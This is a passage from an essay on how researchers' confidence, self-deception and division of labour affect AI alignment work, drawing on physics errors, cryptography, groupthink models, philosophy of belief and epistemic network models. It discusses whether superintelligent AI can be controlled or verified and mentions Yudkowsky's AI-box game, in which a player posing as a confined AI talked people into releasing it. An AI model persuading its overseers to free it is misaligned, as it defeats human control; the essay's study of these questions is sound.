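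Honest people can produce biased results if they check surprising answers more carefully than welcome ones. Jeng gives the example of Nichols and Hull, who ran the first experiment to measure the pressure of light and reported agreement with theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several arithmetic mistakes, including logarithms to the wrong base. The corrected result differed from theory by 10%. If the mistakes had pushed the answer away from the theory, Nichols and Hull would probably have looked for them.

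The same could happen in alignment research. A team that expects its training method to work may search for a bug when the trained model misbehaves, but publish without that search when it behaves well. Physicists guard against this with blind analysis. In one case Jeng describes, researchers thought they had measured the fractional electric charges that theory predicts for quarks. When they added a secret random number to their data and subtracted it only after finishing the calculations, the charges no longer matched the theory.

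Scientists can also underestimate their errors without believing in a particular result. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If scientists judged their errors well and the errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty less than once in a million comparisons. Differences that large occurred in about 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics, and in 12% of comparisons in studies where many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Those laboratories had no favoured conclusion to protect, and underestimated their errors mostly because they failed to allow for mistakes and unforeseen influences.

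That is an argument for wide error bars on any claim that a design is safe, whoever makes it. Suppose an argument for a design puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 2% chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021

or about 1 in 480, some twenty times the original figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which confident people tend to leave out.

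Physicists eventually found their errors because they could measure again. *Hubble tensions* (2022) describes how estimates of the universe's expansion rate disagreed far more than their error bars allowed until astronomers began comparing several independent methods around 2000. Alignment researchers can also use independent methods, but they have no superhuman system to check the answer on.

### Designers and their own flaws

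Designers are badly placed to find flaws in their own designs, even if they have no wish to deceive themselves. Cryptographers learned this about ciphers, which are methods of scrambling messages. In *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best in the field, can create a cipher that they can't break themselves. People now call this Schneier's law.

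A cipher designer tries the attacks he can think of and fixes the flaws they expose. The remaining flaws are ones he did not think of, so the cipher keeps passing his tests and his confidence grows, although it may be as weak as before. Schneier said other people should attack the cipher for years, but outsiders can find a flaw much sooner. In 1998, Deutsche Telekom entered a cipher called MAGENTA in an American government competition, and other cryptographers found a weakness at the conference where its designers presented it.

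An AI developer who invents a training method and then writes the tests for it is in the same position as a cipher designer testing their own cipher. The assumption that caused a flaw in the method may also keep the developer from testing for it. Outside experts are harder to use here than in cryptography, though, because anyone can study a published cipher, but only a few groups can afford to train a large model and examine the result.

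The comparison is too harsh on AI designers in one way. A cipher has to withstand clever people looking for its weaknesses. A non-agentic system of the kind Bengio wants to build would not look for weaknesses in its own design, so it might be safe despite flaws that would ruin a cipher. But this holds only if the system has no goals, and a flaw in the design might give it some.

### How denial spreads through a group

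Colleagues may fail to correct an overconfident researcher because they have the same reasons to ignore bad news. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou worked out when this happens. In his model, people feel dread when they expect something bad. They can avoid the dread by ignoring bad news, but then they continue with plans they should have changed. They need not choose this consciously. They may pay less attention to the news or forget it sooner.

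Invented numbers show how one person's denial can cause another's. Suppose a researcher learns that her company's approach has a dangerous flaw, which will cost her 4. If her colleague ignores the flaw and carries on, he makes matters worse and it will cost her 12. Her dread is half of the loss she expects. If she ignores the news she feels no dread, but her own mistakes cost her 3. The table gives her dread or the cost of her mistakes in each case:

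| | Colleague faces the news | Colleague ignores the news |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 2 | 6 |
| She ignores the news | 3 | 3 |

If her colleague is realistic, she does better to be realistic too. If he is in denial, the truth is so much worse that she does better to join him. The same is true for him, so they can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Counting the loss itself, each is worse off by 6 under shared realism and by 15 under shared denial. Once both are in denial, neither does better by becoming realistic alone.

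Denial spreads here because the colleague's denial harms her. If his stubborn work helped her, say by cutting her loss from 4 to 2, her dread would be only 1 and she would have even less reason to ignore the news. Bénabou concluded that denial is contagious when other people's denial makes one's own situation worse. It also tends to spread down a hierarchy, since employees suffer more from their leaders' mistakes than leaders do from any one employee's.

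AI development seems to fit the dangerous case, since one reckless company can endanger everyone. People who work in AI have even more to dread if they believe their leaders and rivals will press on regardless. Bénabou also explains why such groups silence critics, even if every member would earlier have agreed to protect those critics. Once people rely on a comforting belief, a critic takes it away. Rules that protect dissent therefore work best if a group adopts them before bad news arrives.

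An organisation's official confidence can drift far from the facts, as NASA's did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA had officially put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 launches, or about one disaster in 270 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that some working engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. The gap doesn't prove that denial spread in the way Bénabou describes, because managers may not have listened to the engineers.

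Not everyone at leading AI companies seems to deny the danger, either. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Hubinger, who works for him, also gives a frightening figure. People at these companies could still admit that AI is dangerous but overrate their own company's ability to handle it, and Bénabou's model would apply to that narrower kind of denial too.

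### Deciding that the work is done

A confident researcher may also stop working on the problem, as Garriga-Alonso did in December 2025. He had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and he told Transformer there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He expects failures to be survivable, and he also thinks language models understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from human writing.

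He has a point about human values. In 2019 Bengio, Russell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever understand them. The leading example of machine learning at the time was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and had no contact with human values. Training language models on text later solved much of that problem as a side effect, so someone who became more optimistic as a result was responding to evidence.

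But a system can understand human values without acting on them, and the evidence comes from systems that people can still check. Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. If he is right, the speculative work Garriga-Alonso gave up is among the most useful available, because researchers would need to finish it before such models arrive.

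Even a researcher who shares Garriga-Alonso's optimism could have reason to stay in the field. Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, so a complete solution to alignment would remove only about a seventh as much risk as he once thought it might. That makes the work much less valuable, but preventing a 5% chance of human extinction could still be worth more than almost anything else a researcher might do. One departure makes little difference to the field, but if many people reason as Garriga-Alonso did, too few may be left to work on the hardest part of the problem.

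### Whether control is possible at all

Confidence does more damage if no safe design exists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people may never be able to control a superintelligent system. Computer scientists normally ask whether a problem has a solution before they spend years on it, and he complains that researchers have skipped this step. He knows of no proof that the control problem has a solution.

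He also argues that control and safety conflict. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One that interprets it sensibly waits for a safe place. One that understands the passenger even better drives on to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet. At the extreme, the car acts without orders and takes the passenger to the gym for his own good. Each step may make the car safer or more helpful, but it leaves the passenger with less control.

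This is a good argument that we can't have both complete control and complete safety. It is a weaker argument against a safe AI design, which only has to give good reason to expect no serious harm. A car that doesn't stop on the motorway when told to could meet that standard.

Yampolskiy adds that a less intelligent being can't predict everything a more intelligent one will do. This is true, but people don't always need such predictions. A chess player can't foresee every move of a much stronger program, or he would play as well as it does. But he can confidently predict that it will beat him and make only legal moves.

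The most exact part of his case draws on impossibility results in mathematics, including Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never printing the word "launch". This holds for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the word "launch". To find out whether some program P stops, she could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word only if P stops. The checker would therefore tell her whether P stops, for any P, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect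 checker can't exist.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of verifying that a particular AI system is safe. It applies to procedures that have to work for every program, whereas a designer needs to check only one, which she can write so that it is easy to check. Suppose the last step of her program can print only "yes" or "no". Anyone who reads that step can be certain that the program will never print "launch", however obscure the rest of it is. Programmers have proved much more demanding properties of real software by designing the program and the proof together.

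Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a single run of a fixed neural network with a limited input. There are finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all, but in practice there are far too many. If each of 1,000 positions in a text can hold any of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The obstacle is the size of the task, which a cleverly structured design might reduce.

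A defender of Yampolskiy can reply that the easily checked program is safe only in a trivial sense. A system that only answers "yes" or "no" could still persuade somebody to launch a missile. Nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a property that could be proved, and developers don't train today's networks to be easy to check. Restrictions strict enough to allow a proof may also make a system much less useful. These difficulties are serious, but they don't prove that a safe design is impossible.

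Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers skipped the step of showing that safe AI is possible is still a good one. People who are sure that a safe design exists have little reason to look for a proof that it doesn't. If such a proof exists, their confidence delays its discovery and encourages companies to keep building systems that nobody will ever be able to control. But Yampolskiy's view could also do damage, because a funder who took his argument as settled would stop paying for designs that people can check, which are the obvious way around Rice's theorem.

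### Optimists with evidence and pessimists with motives

A person can want something to be true and still have good evidence for it. Leike, for instance, points to both the results of recent alignment work and the problems that remain unsolved. Garriga-Alonso may be wrong about superhuman systems, but he gave reasons that others can examine.

Pessimists have motives as well. Organisations that warn about AI raise money partly because people are frightened. A researcher who gave up a well-paid job over the danger would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Experiments that Kunda reviewed suggest that people adjust their attitudes to justify sacrifices or foolish-looking choices they made freely. This could apply to leaving an AI company as much as to staying at one.

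The field may also lean towards pessimism even if everyone in it reasons well. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to start working on safety, and people like Garriga-Alonso, who decide that the problem is under control, are more likely to leave. So widespread worry among safety researchers is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

Bengio now has as strong a motive to believe in Scientist AI as he once had to believe that his earlier work was harmless. He has staked his reputation on it, and two governments have funded it. His earlier self-deception is a reason to treat his present confidence with caution. But nobody could test his earlier belief that someone would find a fix. He has now said what he thinks the fix is, and LawZero's experiments could prove him wrong.

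## The case for working on it without believing it will succeed

The arguments so far mostly assume that researchers' expectations determine how hard they work. If a researcher could work just as hard on a problem she expected to fail at, she would not need to deceive herself. Whether that is possible and sensible depends partly on an old dispute about believing things without enough evidence.

### Clifford and James

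In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unfit to carry emigrants and would be expensive to repair. He persuades himself that it is safe by recalling the many storms it has survived and trusting in Providence, then lets it sail. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty even though he sincerely thought the ship was sound, because he had reached that belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

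Clifford thought the owner should have inspected the ship however sure he was. But he thought the owner's belief would matter even with an inspection, because people who already hold a strong belief, or want to, can't investigate as fairly as people who are really in doubt. Kunda's experiments suggest he was right.

William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that Clifford had worried only about the risk of believing falsehoods, and not about the risk of missing important truths while waiting for sufficient evidence. James thought people are entitled to let their hopes decide a question if the evidence can't settle it and they face what he called a "genuine option". This means that both answers seem possible to them, they can't avoid choosing, and the choice is momentous, for instance because the opportunity won't come again.

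James was defending religious faith, and he thought scientists rarely face such choices. Facts about nature don't depend on what anyone believes, and a chemist who spends a year on a wrong hypothesis loses only the year. So, like Clifford, he wanted scientists to judge results impartially. But he thought passion helped scientists make discoveries, and that the best investigator is eager for one answer but equally nervous about being deceived.

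Alignment researchers may have less time than the chemist. But a deadline only requires them to choose what to work on, which they can do without deciding whether a safe design exists.

### Beliefs that help make themselves true

James made a narrower argument in his essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*, which is included in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. He describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. If the climber is confident, he jumps well and survives. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps and falls. Whichever he believes turns out to be true, so James concluded that the climber should believe he will succeed. This argument doesn't rely on anyone's right to believe what the evidence leaves open.

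The argument applies only if the outcome depends on the belief. Suppose that when the climber's confidence is c, his true chance of making the leap is

p = 0.2 + 0.5c

If the climber is 20% confident of succeeding, his chance is 30%. If he is 90% confident, it rises to 65%. The extra confidence helps him, but he is now overconfident. His confidence matches his chance only at 40%. James would be right that each belief proves true only if confidence mattered more, so that a climber who is 10% confident had a 10% chance and one who is 90% confident had a 90% chance. The climber could then choose the more useful belief without believing anything false.

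Few cases in alignment research are like the climber's. He has no substitute for confidence, because doubt itself spoils his jump. Confidence can also affect whether anyone finds a safe design, but mostly through how hard researchers work. A researcher who did the same work for some other reason would have the same chance of success.

James's argument fits cooperation better. He described a few robbers looting a train full of individually brave passengers. The robbers can rely on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers all believed that the rest would resist, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. The belief has to be widely shared, since a passenger who resists alone gets shot. AI companies that would slow down if they expected their rivals to do the same are in a similar position. But the belief they need is about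 their rivals, and they could hold it while doubting that anyone will find a safe design.

### Hope, acceptance and endorsement

Clifford himself wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because acting is how we get better evidence. By his standard, a researcher may spend years testing a design she thinks will probably fail. Several philosophers have tried to describe the attitude she would need to do this.

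Charles Sanders Peirce, a friend of James, appealed to hope. In *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* (1869), he considered a man in a life-and-death struggle. If the man is too weak to win, it makes no difference what he does, so he should act on the hope that he is strong enough. Peirce thought inquirers should likewise hope that their questions have answers.

This reasoning works only if nothing else is worth doing when the hope is false. If nobody can find a safe AI design in time, it matters a great deal whether people used that time to persuade governments to stop dangerous AI development. A researcher who plans only for success will neglect that work.

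L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished belief from acceptance. People who believe something are disposed to feel that it is true, which they can't do at will. People who accept something adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, whatever she feels. A researcher can likewise accept that interpretability will work on much larger models and plan her experiments accordingly.

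But she still has to choose which premise to accept. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated the reasons for treating a theory as established from the reasons for pursuing it. He thought it rational to pursue an approach that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if the rivals have solved more in total. *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022) mentions other reasons, such as a theory being testable or suggesting new experiments. These are good reasons to work on a theory, though they don't make it more likely to be true.

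Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), combined commitment and pursuit in a single attitude. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Like most of her colleagues, she thinks the moth's brilliant colours warn predators that it is toxic. But she decides to work on a newer idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because few people are studying it. She defends the idea in her papers and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

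Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. Ellie uses the theory as a premise in her research, plans her work around it and keeps defending it against serious objections. To count as endorsing it, she must not know it is false, and she must aim to help the field as a whole find the truth. Believing something you think is probably false is irrational, but Fleisher argues that endorsing it can be rational, much as guessing can. On his account, a proof that no safe AI design can exist would make it wrong to keep endorsing one, but a series of failed experiments might not.

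Endorsement is risky when outsiders are listening. Some philosophers object that it is insincere to assert what you don't believe. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that it need not be, because it is not deceptive. That is plausible among entomologists, who know how their colleagues argue. But Fleisher also thinks policy-makers should defer to experts, and a policy-maker who hears a researcher defend her design may assume she believes it will work. That mistake matters more in AI safety than in entomology, so an alignment researcher who endorses a design should tell outsiders separately how likely she thinks it is to work.

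### Yudkowsky and the log-odds of survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at a harsher version of this position. In *Trying to Try* (2008), he warned that people who say they will "try" often aim only to convince themselves that they made an effort. That is much easier than succeeding, so they stop too early. He wanted people to aim for the result, even if they knew they might fail.

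In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he applied this to problems that look impossible because nobody has any idea how to solve them. His example was a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, through typed conversation alone, to release it. He played five games, with money at stake, against people who doubted he could do it. He won three and never revealed how. The games show that he could do something others thought impossible, but persuading a person in one conversation is very different from aligning a superhuman system.

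Yudkowsky didn't claim in that essay that alignment would probably succeed. He said he couldn't estimate the chance because it depended so heavily on his own choices and on things he didn't yet know. By 2022 he thought the chance of survival was close to zero. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which he posted on April Fools' Day but seems to have largely meant, he proposed that people judge their work by how much it raises humanity's log-odds of survival.

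If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. At a 1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 99 and the log-odds are about −6.6. A project that doubles the odds to 2 to 99 raises the log-odds to about −5.6. The same one-bit gain has very different effects on the probability, depending on where it starts:

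| Chance of survival before | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |

Suppose the chance of survival starts at 1% and seven groups each double the odds. The odds become 128 to 99, or a 56% chance. The first group raised the chance by only one percentage point and the last by 17. If the first group judged its work by the change in probability, it might have thought the work was nearly pointless, but measured in log-odds, each group contributed the same amount, one bit.

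But the other six groups may never appear. The first group would then have raised the chance of survival by only one percentage point, and should have chosen any project that would have raised it by two. So log-odds may help a pessimist stay motivated, but she should choose between projects by how much they raise the probability. In practice, she could hardly measure either, because nobody can reliably tell whether a project has raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, a gain of about one bit, or left it unchanged.

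In his post, Yudkowsky also warned that people who accept that their situation is hopeless may assume something convenient and then work only on the case where it is true. They may get away with this once, but they tend to do it repeatedly. If a researcher relies on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, her work has less than a 1% chance of being relevant.

### Bengio's precautionary argument

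Bengio is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but one of his arguments for trying doesn't require much hope. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that he can't accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies. Given those stakes, he thinks it would be "irrational not to give it a shot", even with no guarantee that Scientist AI will work.

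Invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and a project costing $1 billion has a one-in-ten chance of removing that risk. The project saves an expected

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8,000,000 lives

at $125 each. Few things anyone could buy are better value, although the project will probably fail. If its chance of working were one in a million, it would save an expected 80 lives at $12.5 million each. That is roughly the value American regulators put on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the project would no longer be an obvious bargain.

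Bengio argues from the stakes, but he also cited his theoretical results and said he didn't see a better path. Those are claims about how likely Scientist AI is to work compared with the alternatives. Without them, the stakes would be a reason to try something, but not to try Scientist AI in particular.

### Keeping going against one's own estimate

People may not be able to work for long on a problem they expect to fail at, even if doing so is rational. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (2019) that people often abandon difficult goals because they lose confidence, rather than because they lack willpower. A novelist's many rejections are painful, but they are also evidence that she will never succeed. People who persevere tend to respond to such evidence in a way that protects their confidence.

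That counts against the view that commitment can replace belief. If Morton and Paul are right, many people who seem to keep going by sheer determination are keeping their estimates of their chances high. Researchers who expect to fail would then be the most likely to quit.

Morton and Paul think this kind of resilience can be rational, within limits. They argue that the evidence often permits more than one reasonable response. Someone committed to a goal can therefore demand more evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering her expectations, because this protects her from despair. Suppose an alignment method fails three tests. An observer might cut his estimate of its chance of success from 30% to 10%, while the researcher who invented it reasonably waits for a fourth failure before lowering hers. If her estimate is still 30% after ten failures, she is deluding herself, and Morton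 and Paul would say she ought to quit.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's account has trouble reconciling the different standards the researcher would use before and after committing to a project. If she were choosing a project today, the three failures might put her off this one, and she carries on only because she chose it earlier. The unclear evidence in alignment makes this problem worse, since almost any level of optimism could pass as grit.

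This defence also does little for someone who puts the chance of success at 1% from the start, because she has no confidence to protect. But Morton and Paul say that a person can rationally persist without being anywhere near certain of success, as long as she doesn't see another option she would prefer overall. So her position can be reasonable if the stakes are high enough. She may still find it hard to bear, and *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) suggests that hope could help, since a person can hope for something she doesn't expect.

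An experiment that Morton and Paul cite suggests another. Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker studied a test of spatial reasoning on which men usually do better than women. When they made everyone answer every question, the difference largely disappeared. Women had apparently done worse because they were less confident and skipped more questions. A fixed contract or a promise to colleagues might similarly reduce the effect of low confidence on researchers. But a test takes minutes, and a rule that makes people produce answers won't necessarily make them think creatively for years.

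Some people keep working without much confidence, as Hubinger does. Bengio said that deciding to do something about the danger saved him from his anxiety, and he made that decision well before he became confident. These cases don't show that most people could do the same, because the researchers who gave up are harder to see. MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public warnings after its leaders lost hope in alignment. That seems like a sensible response to a low estimated chance of success, but it is not an example of working on a safe design regardless of the odds.

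### Small chances of huge gains

If enormous stakes justify work that will probably fail, they may seem to justify almost anything. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence however unlikely it is, because the possible reward is infinite. William James replied that Pascal's reasoning would equally support a man who claimed to be the Mahdi, a promised redeemer in Islam, and offered infinite happiness to everyone who believed in him. Similarly, a crank whose plan for aligning AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of working could argue for funding by multiplying that chance by trillions of future lives.

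The obvious answer, ignoring very small chances, is hard to apply consistently, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you can trade a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly greater one. That seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies your chance by 0.99 and vastly increases the benefit, which seems just as good. After 2,000 such trades, your chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, although it looks no worse than the one before.

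Alignment researchers can avoid most of this problem, because few of them think the danger is tiny. Even Dalrymple's lowered estimate of the risk was at least 5%. One person's chance of making a difference may be tiny, however. If 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each accounts on average for a reduction of one in 100,000. But each is contributing to a project with a reasonable chance of doing some good, as a nurse does in a vaccination campaign. This defence depends on the whole field's estimated chance of success, so someone who put that at one in a billion couldn't use it.

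High stakes also don't help researchers choose between approaches to alignment. If two designs would prevent the same catastrophe and require the same resources, one with a 2% chance of working is twice as good as one with a 1% chance, whether eight billion or eight trillion lives are at stake. Researchers therefore still need to compare each design's chances honestly, even if all the chances are low.

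Higher stakes also increase the possible harm. A project with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one, perhaps by making dangerous systems easier to build, is worse than doing nothing, and higher stakes make it even worse. A researcher can reasonably work on a safe design she expects to fail, but she needs good reason to think her work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

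## The case for a research community that disagrees

The arguments about effort, self-deception and commitment mostly concern what a single researcher should believe. Some philosophers of science ask instead which mix of beliefs among researchers gives a field the best chance of success. On their view, a belief that would harm the field if everyone held it may be useful if only a few people do.

### Why a field should divide its effort

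In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a day in 1787 when chemists were choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning the evidence favours the phlogiston theory by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the news. With the evidence so evenly balanced, Kitcher thought chemistry would do better if some chemists were slower to see which theory was ahead.

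He thought geology had benefited from such people. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents could not move, because the forces required would be impossibly large. A few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and geologists now accept that continents move.

Kitcher built a model to show when a field should divide its researchers between approaches. The example here uses invented numbers and treats two approaches as independent, whereas Kitcher assumed for simplicity that they could not both succeed. Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two approaches to a problem, A and B. If n people work on an approach, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. Each extra person halves the gap between the approach's probability of success and its limit, which is 0.6 for A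 and 0.3 for B. Adding people cannot raise the probability above that limit, because the idea behind the approach may be wrong.

One person working alone has a 30% chance of success with A and a 15% chance with B. If all ten therefore choose A, the field succeeds with a probability of about 0.60, and the tenth person has added only 0.0006 to it. If seven choose A and three choose B, A's chance barely falls, to 0.595, while B's rises from nothing to 0.263. The field fails only if both approaches fail, so its chance of success is

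1 − (1 − 0.595)(1 − 0.263) ≈ 0.70

The table shows what happens with other splits.

| Researchers on B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.30 |

Now suppose three of the ten wrongly think that B's limit is 0.7. They choose B, and their mistake raises the field's chance from 0.60 to 0.70. The field still gains if as many as eight people make the mistake, but if all ten do, the chance falls to 0.30. Overconfidence helps only if people are overconfident about different things, and researchers who read the same papers and apply to the same funders may well overrate the same approach.

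The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that models of this kind assume that people can predict what future research will find. Nobody could give an AI safety funder reliable figures like 0.6 and 0.3. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust the model's exact split, but it makes splitting more attractive. If the researchers have the figures for A and B the wrong way round, putting everyone on their favourite gives the field a 0.30 chance of success, while putting seven on it and three on the other gives 0.67. Shaw himself proposes awarding research funding by lottery, which would also spread it around.

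Dividing the effort does not always help. Kitcher found that it helps when the field is large, when extra people quickly raise an approach's chance of success, and when neither approach is much more promising than the other. Closing half the gap with each new person is very fast for research. If each person closed only 5% of it, ten people on A would have a 24% chance of success, and moving one of them to B would lower the field's chance to 23%.

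Some approaches also need a critical mass of people before they produce anything. A researcher who leaves the dominant approach to work on one of these alone achieves nothing, so everyone stays, even if the field would do better with a large group on each. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the new approach. Bengio has done something like this with LawZero, since one researcher could hardly have trained a Scientist AI alone.

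### Credit instead of false belief

The field needs three people to work on B, but they don't need to overrate it. Kitcher noted that a researcher who only wants to hold true beliefs herself has little reason to work on the less promising idea. She does have a reason if she wants the whole field to find the answer. Fleisher's entomologist thinks this way when she takes up a theory because few people are studying it.

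Kitcher also showed that selfish researchers can divide the work. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. If all ten work on A, each has about a 6% chance. The first to move to B would have a 15% chance, so people start to move.

They stop when seven are on A and three are on B. Each person on A then has an 8.5% chance of winning the prize, which would fall to 7.0% if they moved to B. Each person on B has an 8.8% chance, which would fall to 7.5% if they moved to A. Nobody would gain by moving, even though everyone knows A is more likely to work. These figures, like Kitcher's, leave out cases where both approaches succeed. If a coin toss decided the prize in those cases, eight people would choose A and two would choose B, and the field's chance of success would be 0.69.

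Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This priority rule gives researchers a reason to leave a crowded approach for one with fewer competitors, even if their beliefs about each approach's chances are accurate. If Strevens is right, the benefits of variety to a field don't justify anyone's overconfidence.

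Strevens argued that the priority rule works best where later successes add little to the first one. Alignment doesn't fit that condition well, because nobody can yet reliably check whether a design is safe. A second design that worked for different reasons would be valuable in case the first had a hidden flaw, but researchers who cared only about being first would have too little reason to look for one.

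The rule may also distribute credit badly. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out that no central authority awards credit. Scientists each credit whoever they believe came first, and they often haven't heard of the person who did. For example, social scientists credit Thomas Schelling with the "Schelling model" of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on work from twenty years earlier.

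Rubin and Schneider argue that well-connected scientists can therefore collect credit that others earned, and that this can make the division of labour worse than it could be. An unknown researcher who expects a famous laboratory to get the credit for her idea has less reason to risk working on B. AI safety researchers also depend on funders and employers who pay them before they have discovered anything. If those funders and employers all favour A, the prospect of later credit may not be enough to keep anyone working on B.

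### How stubborn researchers keep an idea alive

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each approach is, but real researchers have to find out, and they may abandon a good approach before they have learned enough about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far his results hold.

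In the simplest version, doctors choose between an old drug that works in 50% of patients and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she currently thinks is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. The new drug works in 50.1% of patients. But only doctors who use it produce evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to drop it, nobody will ever discover the mistake.

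Zollman found that doctors who each heard from only a few colleagues made this mistake less often than doctors who all shared everything. Unlucky results in one place misled only a few of them, and the rest kept testing the new drug. The doctors who shared less took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. Zollman's 2010 model represents it as a strong initial belief. Suppose the old drug works in 45% of patients and two doctors both expect the new one to work in 50%. The first doctor holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten patients, and the second as if she had seen 1,000. Both then see the new drug work in only three of ten patients. The first doctor's estimate falls to 8 in 20, or 40%, so she goes back to the old drug. The stubborn doctor's estimate falls only to 503 in 1,010, or 49.8%, so she keeps using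 the new one. If the bad result was a fluke, her later results can persuade her colleague to try it again.

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a respected gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria can't live in the human stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Most researchers concentrated on stomach acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Palmer may have done less damage than this suggests, because few researchers seem to have been working on bacteria by then. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success. The authorities eventually fined him, and his stubbornness could not help the field because he could not get his results published.

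Zollman found the same problem in his model. If doctors are stubborn and also hear little from one another, they may never agree on the better drug. Disagreement is useful only while the evidence is still coming in, so he concluded that a field needs "transient" diversity. A later review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that many known ways to improve a team's solutions work by keeping several candidates under consideration for longer.

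Rosenstock and colleagues ran Zollman's model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. They found that sharing less helps only when the problem is very hard, because there are few doctors, each sees few patients per round, or the drugs are almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, raising the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% cut the benefit of sharing less to under two percentage points, and at 52.5% the benefit disappeared.

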